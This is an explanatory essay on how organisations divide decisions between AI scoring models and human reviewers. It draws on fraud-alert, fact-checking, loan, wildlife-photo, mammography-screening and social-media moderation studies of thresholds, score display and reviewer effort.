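In some systems, a case goes through automatically if no one reviews it in time. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, lets a bank hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or an hour at night. After that the payment goes through, and the bank can't reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system using the Brazilian central bank's published data.

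Shift timing greatly affected how many alerts expired before anyone looked at them. In the simulation, 52% expired when analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when the same number of hours followed the daily pattern of payments.

The researchers also compared two rules. The fixed rule blocks the payments with the highest scores and sends the next highest to analysts. The queue-aware rule blocks no payments automatically and raises the score required for review as the queue grows.

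| | Fixed rule, six analysts | Queue-aware, six | Fixed rule, three analysts | Queue-aware, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expired | 2% | 1% | 77% | 12% |
| Victims' money stopped before payment | 57% | 52% | 24% | 40% |
| Victims' money lost | 12% | 22% | 32% | 31% |

The fixed rule lost much less money than the queue-aware rule with six analysts, and about the same amount with three. The simulation assumed that every bank in Brazil used the same rule, which let other banks catch some of the stolen money as criminals moved it on. Without that assumption, the fixed rule would have lost more. The second row of the table is more relevant to a single bank, and there the queue-aware rule did clearly better with three analysts. An early result suggested that it also lost less money with four analysts, but Zeimarani and colleagues couldn't confirm this when they repeated the test with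 new simulated data.

Neither rule could make up for poor scores. When the researchers added a moderate amount of noise, so many payments had scores near the maximum that the queue-aware rule could no longer distinguish between them, and 99% of its alerts expired. With the most noise, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days. The researchers also assumed how fast and accurate the analysts were, for example that they took about six minutes over a typical case and caught 55% of the scams in which criminals persuade people to send money.

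### Less checking under pressure

The simulated analysts in PixSim were just as accurate when they were busy. Real reviewers can also cope with a long queue by spending less time on each case. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a sensible response to the costs. In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and checks it properly only if that chance is above

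cost of an hour's delay to the queue ÷ (reviewer's skill × cost of a missed error)

As the queue grows, delay does more harm, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each. The effect is strongest when risky drafts become more common, because these need more checking and so lengthen the queue. In one example, a rise in risky drafts raises the threshold for checking from about an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer would now pass a draft with a 20% chance of error unchecked. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the time spent checking falls from about 46 minutes to 13.

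The model is theoretical, but there is some evidence that real reviewers behave this way. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time for each application after certain promotions. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An insurer could look for the same pattern by comparing how long handlers spend on similar claims in quiet and busy weeks, and how many seeded frauds they catch in each.

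## Whether reviewers should see the machine's score

A handler with 12 minutes for a claim may work faster if the screen shows the model's fraud score, but may also stop investigating once the score seems conclusive. An organisation has four main choices about what to show, illustrated here with a claim scored 0.40.

| Choice | What the handler sees |
|---|---|
| Full score | "40% likely to be fraudulent" |
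| Coarse band or recommendation | "Medium risk", or "Above the referral line" |
| Notice of escalation | "The software did not settle this claim" |
| Score after judgement | Nothing until the handler records a decision, then "40%" |

### Information, anchoring and effort

A score gives the handler an estimate of how suspicious a claim is before they examine it. Suppose 15% of the claims in the queue are fraudulent, and a handler notices a flaw in a receipt that is four times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. Without a score, the handler should put the chance of fraud at about 41%. With a score of 0.05, the chance is about 17%, and with a score of 0.80 it is about 94%, so the same flaw could justify paying one claim and refusing another.

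This calculation assumes that the model's score doesn't already reflect the flaw. If the score already reflects the receipt, the handler is counting the same evidence twice. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) discusses this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect.

The main objection to showing scores is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have seen even when other evidence should move them away from it. A handler who sees a score of 0.05 may explain away the flawed receipt, or may never open the file. People can also give a good score too little weight, as most of the bail judges did. Showing the score helps only if the information it adds outweighs the anchoring and reviewers' reduced effort.

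### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested score display and automation together. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web first. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers. They paid participants 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with accuracy.

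The method depends on one curve, V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x. If software acts alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The organisation should therefore automate a statement when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements with the machine's score on screen. At a score of 0.50, people were right 62% of the time and software would have been right 50% of the time. The two were equally accurate at about 0.33 and 0.69. Software did better outside that range, so the resulting rule is to automate cases scoring below 0.33 or above 0.69 and send the rest to people.

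V(x) should never fall below the software's accuracy, because a person could copy the score. It did because participants trusted their own research too much, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's neglect of the score would have added only 0.1 points.

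The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of several designs, then tested those designs on 2,000 new participants in September. They had filed the plan for this stage on 30 August in their trial registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Each participant judged eight statements under each of five designs, four of which combine two choices.

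| | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides the confident cases | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | 72.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When people decided every statement, showing them the machine's scores raised their accuracy by more than three points, but they remained slightly less accurate than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o decided the high-confidence statements, showing people the scores added only 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. In the fifth design, people decided every statement but, instead of its exact score, saw the average for its band, one of three. They were right 72.5% of the time, about as often as with exact scores.

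When the scores were hidden, the researchers still told participants what share of the statements they would see were true. This was 57% when software took the confident cases. The best range of scores to send to people was a little narrower with hidden scores, at 0.40 to 0.67.

### Why the scores added so little

Accuracy within each band explains the small gain. The software's middle-band figure below is an estimate calculated from the published averages.

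| Score | People without scores | People shown the band | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| 0.40 to 0.68 | 64% | About 64% | About 60% |
| Above 0.68 | 74% | 78% | 81% |

Scores helped people most on statements that the software judged more accurately than they did. People were more accurate in the middle band, but a score gave them little information there, because someone who learns that a statement has a 55% chance of being true still has to find out whether it is.

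The score is more useful where the law requires a person to decide, because the confident cases stay in the queue. Under approve-only automation, for example, handlers receive claims scored 0.97 as well as claims scored 0.40. Hiding the score would discard information about the high-scoring claims, but showing it could lead a busy handler to sign the refusal without reading the file.

In the experiment, showing scores reduced people's effort, but not enough to cancel the benefit. When people decided everything, those shown scores spent an average of about 45 seconds per statement, compared with 48 without scores, and clicked the search link for 37% of statements, compared with 42%. People spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. The researchers estimate that the lost effort reduced the accuracy of people's own research by 0.1 points overall,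 and by 2.7 points on statements scored below 0.25.

Effort can fall much further in other jobs. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort when they had more precise AI advice, and made better decisions with less precise advice.

Review also costs money, which the 0.33 and 0.69 thresholds don't account for. People were about 12 percentage points more accurate than the software at a score of 0.50, and their lead shrank quickly on either side. If a review cost more than about 12% as much as an error, the organisation would do better to automate every case.

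### A projection for a newer model

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 frontier model that had access to web search. They applied the V(x) curve from 2024 to the new model's scores on 5,000 statements, without running new tests with people.

| Projected result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of software alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
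| Accuracy if people see scores and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The researchers put the gain over full automation at 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 points for Sol, which differs slightly from the rounded table. With Sol, people would still review about one statement in seven, but most of these would have scores near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are barely more accurate than the software. Out of 100,000 statements, people would review 13,900 and prevent about 400 errors, or one for every 35 reviews. Having people decide every statement would now reduce accuracy by more than three points, even if they could see the scores.

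The projection may overestimate how much people help. For GPT-4o, the gain measured in the second stage was 1.6 points, not 2.3. The projection also assumes that people do as well on statements Sol is uncertain about as they did on statements GPT-4o was uncertain about. A statement that a strong model can't settle with web search may be harder for a person with a search engine too.

The researchers checked 20 of the cases in which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that small sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is well below the 13.6% in the table. But faulty official answers also lower people's measured accuracy, so it is hard to say how they affect the comparison.

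The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral statements, and they learned the right answer after each one. Claims handlers and moderators have more experience but get much less feedback. In an earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and other colleagues found the reverse pattern. The doctors judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Showing a score might therefore achieve less with professionals, unless the employer also gives them reasons to trust it.

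### A recommendation without the number

Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that people may decide better with less information. They recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or refuse 60 real loan applications whose outcomes were known. The specialists had no AI help on some applications, saw the model's estimated probability on others, and saw only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70% on the rest.

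The yes-or-no signal worked best at the 50% threshold, where specialists were four percentage points more accurate than with the full probability and six points more accurate than without AI. They were also about 7% faster than with the probability. The signals at the other two thresholds did less well, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the benefit.

Removing information can help because it changes which cases people override. Suppose a specialist would approve an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying but refuse one with a 60% chance, when both should be approved. If the screen shows only "above 50%" for both, the specialist may approve both, reasoning that such applicants usually repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong prefer this to showing a false number because "above 50%" is still true. An exaggerated score might also correct people who give scores too little weight, but Agarwal and colleagues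 warn that the effect could wear off once people learn that the scores aren't calibrated.

The loan specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so they would have done best to follow it. The published figures imply that they fell about ten points short of the model when they saw its full probability, and about six points short when they saw the best yes-or-no signal. If the law allowed it, the lender would do better to automate these decisions. A yes-or-no signal alone is mainly useful when a person has to decide and tends to override a better model.

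Showing reviewers only a yes-or-no recommendation could do harm in a queue of uncertain cases. If the model's scores there range from 0.33 to 0.69, a cutoff at 0.50 makes a claim scored 0.51 look the same as one scored 0.69. Neither experiment tested a bare recommendation on cases that software had already filtered.

### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested messages on this kind of case. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. A model had handed over all 80 photographs as uncertain, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right on half.

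Participants who saw no message were right 58.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when participants were told only that the model had deferred. It was about 59% when they were told both that the model had deferred and what it had guessed, and about 56.5% when they were told only the guess. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult, but they didn't measure how long people took.

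The guesses did harm because people and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. On photographs the model got right, most people were already right, so seeing its guess raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. On those it got wrong, people were unsure and easier to mislead, and the guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. With these effects, a guess helps on average only if

5.1 × share right > 8.7 × share wrong

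which requires the model to be right on more than about 63% of the cases it hands over. Across all the photographs this model would have deferred, it was right on 57.7%. A system that routes by confidence tends to create this problem, since it selects the cases on which the model's guess is least reliable.

Telling reviewers that the AI has deferred a case can also mislead them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI system that withheld its doubtful predictions. Withholding them offset part of the harm that wrong predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negatives. One possible explanation is that they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

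An insurer could reduce this risk by explaining what the notice means. One handler might read "The software did not settle this claim" as a sign that the claim is suspicious, and another might think the software found nothing. If the notice also includes the share of such claims that turn out to be fraudulent, say 15%, both handlers start from the same figure. A very low figure could still make handlers more likely to miss fraud, because of the prevalence effect described earlier.

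### Professionals and wrong scores

In an experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021), fraud analysts reviewed real transactions in three stages, first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation of it. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the score, and the explanation recovered only some of the loss. The stages came in a fixed order and few analysts took part, so other changes between the stages might have contributed. Still, faster work with more mistakes is what one would expect if seeing a score makes analysts put in less effort.

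Child-welfare workers coped better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied a hotline where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. According to Bondi and colleagues' summary of the study, staff identified the model's mistakes in many cases, though not necessarily all.

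The score shown to the hotline staff came from administrative records, but the staff also had the caller's account of what had happened, so a wrong score could conflict with something they knew. The participants in the Serengeti experiment had only the same image as the model, so when they found it unclear, they had no other evidence against a wrong guess.

The form of the message may explain another difference. The Serengeti participants saw a plain prediction, such as "no animal present", with no sign of how weak it was. People in the fact-checking experiment saw a calibrated probability, and could tell from a figure such as 0.55 that they should not rely on it. This may be why showing scores on uncertain cases did no measurable harm there. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) describes several earlier experiments in which people did better when they saw the model's confidence along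 with its prediction. But in those experiments no software had filtered the cases beforehand, so the predictions people saw included confident ones.

An insurer can't tell from these studies alone which display would suit its handlers. To find out, it could assign claims at random to different displays and add known frauds and known honest claims to each group. With 200 known frauds per group, a fall in the share missed from 40% to 25% would be clear, while a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Some of the breast-screening trials in the next section combined routing with displayed scores, so they don't isolate the effect of the display.

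### Judging before seeing the score

An organisation can ask reviewers to decide before they see the score, so that it doesn't anchor their first judgement but they can still use it. The reviewer examines the claim, records a decision and perhaps a level of confidence, and then sees the score and may change the decision. If the decision and the score disagree, the system can prompt the reviewer to look again or send the claim to a colleague.

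In an experiment by Papantonis and Belle, 112 people predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, giving their own answer and confidence before they had the model's help. The model's prediction and confidence were enough to improve accuracy, and explanations of the prediction improved people's understanding of the model. People's confidence in their own answers strongly affected the result. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than seeing the score at the start.

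Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the score may not always help. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it, and the fact-checkers' main mistake was trusting their own research too much. Judging first may help reviewers who copy the model but do little for those who already ignore it.

The handler's first answer, given before seeing the score, is still useful as a record. Without it, when a handler agrees with the score, nobody can tell whether the score changed the handler's mind. Papantonis and Belle criticise studies that treat agreement as a sign of trust, because people may reach the same answer on their own.

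Showing reviewers the score can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing 100 honest claims. Handlers who haven't seen the recommendation would approve 95 of them, but handlers who have seen it would approve only 80. The insurer's records would then show 80 mistakes instead of 95, because people copied the model's errors. Audit samples and the cases used to compare people with the model therefore need judgements from reviewers who haven't seen the score.

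If asking handlers for a second judgement after they see the score adds one minute to each of the insurer's 5,850 reviews, it takes about 98 hours a month, most of one handler's working time. The insurer could instead hide the score at first on a random tenth of the claims, which would add about ten hours a month. Checking the decisions that handlers changed after seeing the score against later outcomes would show how often the changes corrected a mistake and how often they introduced one.

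## What trials and policy changes show

The display experiments changed what reviewers saw and kept nearly everything else the same. In a working system, the threshold, display and staffing often change together, and errors in unchecked cases usually stay hidden. In breast screening, some errors do come to light because a cancer that radiologists miss may cause symptoms before the next appointment. Researchers can count these later diagnoses, called interval cancers.

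### A Swedish trial of one reader or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a risk score could identify the mammograms that needed only one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a system that used Transpara, commercial software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. In the second group, two radiologists read the mammograms scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for cancers found at screening.

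| | With Transpara | Double reading without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The Transpara group had a 29% higher detection rate with 44% fewer readings, although the true increase in detection could be from 9% to 51%. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Both groups had the same number of the least aggressive in situ cancers.

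Radiologists in the Transpara group saw the score in their list of cases and again beside the image. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the case themselves. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, using the prevalence effect to reduce false alarms on low-scoring scans and missed cancers on high-scoring ones.

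The software added an extra flag to the 1.2% of mammograms it scored as most suspicious. Radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of them, so they didn't simply follow the software.

The manufacturer had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% scored 10, the score that led to a second reading. At the planned rate, about 1,500 more women would have had a second reader.

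*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women came to light over the next two years in the Transpara group, compared with 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 cancers and 93. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It did so narrowly, because the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

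Screening found 80.5% of known cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. Most of this difference comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the roughly 65 additional cancers not offset by fewer interval cancers. Without the software, radiologists might have found others at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. Interval cancers reveal fast-growing tumours that screening missed, but give little information about slow-growing ones.

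Sixteen radiologists took part, using one make of scanner and one software program in a region that recalls few women, so other screening programmes may get different results. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so they knew the group while reading.

### A German study in which radiologists chose

The PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer, made by Vara, tagged about 57% of scans as normal. A "safety net" covered the 1.5% of scans that the software rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these clear, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change or keep the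 decision.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. They had planned a simple comparison, but then learned that some radiologists used the viewer for scans tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest, because it had a useful zoom function and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. As a result, easy scans were more common in the AI group.

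To correct for this, the researchers reweighted the scans so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and a similar share of scans tagged normal. The correction changed the results substantially.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
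| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the correction, the AI group had a clearly higher recall rate than the comparison group. Afterwards, its rate was slightly lower, and its advantage in finding cancers had more than doubled to 17.6%. The conclusion depends on whether the correction accounted for every relevant difference between the groups. The study understates the benefit of AI if radiologists took the most worrying of the untagged scans to their old software, and overstates it if they used the AI viewer when they had more time to look carefully. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening history to the correction didn't change the result for cancers found. The researchers ran a check in which the true effect should have been zero and got 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so a bias of several points could remain.

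In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, although the second reader might have caught some of them.

Radiologists spent less time on scans tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a warning. The tags may also have made them look less carefully. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where the software had computed the same tags but neither reader used the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 16 more. Chance, or differences between the radiologists who used each viewer,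 could also explain the gap.

PRAIM has not yet published data on interval cancers, and in situ cancers account for 0.6 of the 1.0 additional detections per 1,000 women. The benefit to patients is therefore less certain than the detection rate suggests.

### A simulation with two thresholds

PRAIM grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers on "decision referral", a breast-screening version of the three-zone design in which radiologists judge only the uncertain scans. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this with past German mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a study funded by Vara. The table shows the results for two screening sites whose scans weren't used to develop the software.

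| Who decides | Scans correctly settled as normal by software | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, more automation | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, more cancers found | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

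The software did worse than a radiologist when it judged every scan, but the two together did better than either alone. The last two rows show that with a stricter threshold for calling a scan normal and a looser one for calling it suspicious, the system found more cancers but also raised more false alarms and left radiologists more scans to read.

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, but radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half of the safety-net warnings they saw. Some of those rejections were probably right, so real radiologists might do better or worse than the simulated ones.

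The choice of past cases also affects the results. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, so at least one of the two original readers had noticed something in each case. Excluding cancers that both readers missed hid the software's advantage on any it would have flagged, as well as the shared errors on any it would also have missed. This is the selective-labels problem again, and the retrospective tests of CoDoC avoided part of it by following women for 39 months.

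### Normal reports without a radiologist

These studies differ in what the software could do without a person.

| Study | Role of the software | Did it close cases alone? |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose one reader or two, and displayed scores and marks | No, at least one radiologist read every scan |
| PRAIM | Tagged normal scans and gave warnings | No, two radiologists read every scan |
| Leibig and colleagues | Settled confident cases | Only in simulation |

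MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide how many people look at a case. It doesn't test automatic resolution.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They assumed that radiologists would have read the remaining scans exactly as before, although cancer would have been more than twice as common among them. The experiments on prevalence suggest that this increase would lead radiologists to miss fewer cancers and recall more healthy women.

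In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared two strategies for reading mammograms from the same 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. One was standard double reading. In the other, scans that the AI system Transpara rated low-risk were reported as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. Detection rates also rose, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

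Every scan went through both strategies, so radiologists still read the scans that Transpara had called normal, and the researchers could see any cancers that it missed and they found. A programme that used only the second strategy would lose this check. It would have to audit a sample of the scans called normal or wait for interval cancers to appear.

A screening service that routes cases by confidence would have to monitor its threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. The threshold had to be reset because the new cases differed from the old ones.

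### YouTube and Facebook without their reviewers

In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic kept the people who reviewed posts for YouTube and Facebook out of their offices, so both companies relied more on software. That August, YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch more, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

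| YouTube videos, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. People appealed against slightly less than 3% of removals in both periods, so a change in how often they appealed doesn't explain the rise. The rise is good evidence that wrongful removals became more common, but appeals give only a minimum for how many there were. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of all removals. Uploaders may also have had less reason to appeal than before, because YouTube generally didn't penalise their accounts for videos removed without human review.

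In September 2020 YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human reviewers. The company had changed the threshold and staffing at the same time, while people were spending more time online, so the separate effects of these three changes can't be determined from the figures.

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because it had extended its detection software to more languages. Over the same period, the number for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to about 275,000 on Instagram. The company said it depended heavily on people for these posts. The Instagram figure returned to about 1.3 million in the third quarter, as reviewers came back.

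Losing reviewers can therefore lead to more or fewer removals, depending on what the software does with the posts it used to send to reviewers. The number of appeals at Facebook fell in this period because the company couldn't always offer one, so it is a poor measure of the company's mistakes.

### Meta's higher threshold since 2025

In January 2025 Meta raised the confidence thresholds its software had to meet before removing a post. Meta's later reports give figures for enforcement mistakes, which are posts it removed wrongly, and for prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. Meta estimates prevalence from samples that people label.

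In its first report after the change, Meta said mistakes had fallen by about 50%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall in weekly mistakes in the United States at more than 75%. The company then began to publish its worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

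However, a company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. Social Media Today raised this objection, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that more enforcement brings more false positives even at a stable precision. Total removals fell by as much as 50% after the change, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If 100 of every 1,000 removals were wrong before, halving removals at the same precision would cut the mistakes to 50. A 75% reduction in mistakes would leave 25 among 500 removals, so precision would have risen from 90% to 95%. But the 75% figure is for the United States, and Meta published no worldwide precision figure for 2024 to compare with the later ones.

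Precision also does not measure how much violating content stays up. Meta reported that prevalence was stable for most kinds of violation, and that the main exception on Facebook was violent and graphic content.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
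| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The first rise is the clearest sign of a drawback, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes it partly to the work on reducing mistakes. Bullying and harassment also rose slightly that quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

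The later figures are harder to compare. Better training for the people who label samples can raise measured prevalence even when users see no more violations than before, as happened with violent content in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In March 2026, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards, so the last row of the table may rest on a different method from the first. Meta also disclosed in that report that a software bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, which shows that mistakes can rise sharply for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

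In January 2025 Meta also narrowed its rules on hate speech, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, began to wait for user reports before acting on less serious violations, and added layers of review before some removals. Narrower rules alone lower measured prevalence, because posts that the rules now allow no longer count as violations. By 2026 language models were also replacing many of the human reviewers. Meta credits such models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026.

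### Separating the threshold, the display and the reviewers

Simulations such as Leibig and colleagues' are the best way to study a threshold by itself, since researchers can try many settings on the same cases. But these simulations, like the CoDoC tests, reuse past human decisions, so they can't show how people would respond to a different queue or a new screen.

MASAI measured that response, and random assignment makes it likely that the new system caused the higher detection rate. The trial can't show how much each part of the system contributed. Removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, which suggests that the scores and marks caused most of the increase. Testing this would require a third group of women, for whom the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, but the radiologists saw neither the score nor the marks. A fourth group, with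 two readers who saw both, would show how many more cancers are found with a second reader.

PRAIM provides direct evidence about one kind of display, a warning, because it recorded each radiologist's decision before and after the warning appeared. Its comparison of scans read with and without AI is weaker because radiologists chose which scans went in each group. The Spanish trial removed differences between patients by applying both strategies to the same women, but its second strategy both reported some scans as normal automatically and provided AI support for reading the rest.

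The platform figures compare different periods, and rules, staff, users and measurement were all changing between them. Meta could isolate the threshold's effect with an experiment, because raising the threshold affects only posts that score between the old level and the new one. If the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and the scores were calibrated and evenly spread, about 85 of every 100 posts in that range would break the rules and 15 would be harmless. Meta could apply the old threshold to a random half of these posts and the new one to the other half, with the same rules and reviewers. People who didn't know the scores could then label a sample from each half. The results would show how many harmless posts the higher threshold saved from removal, and how many people saw the violations it left up.
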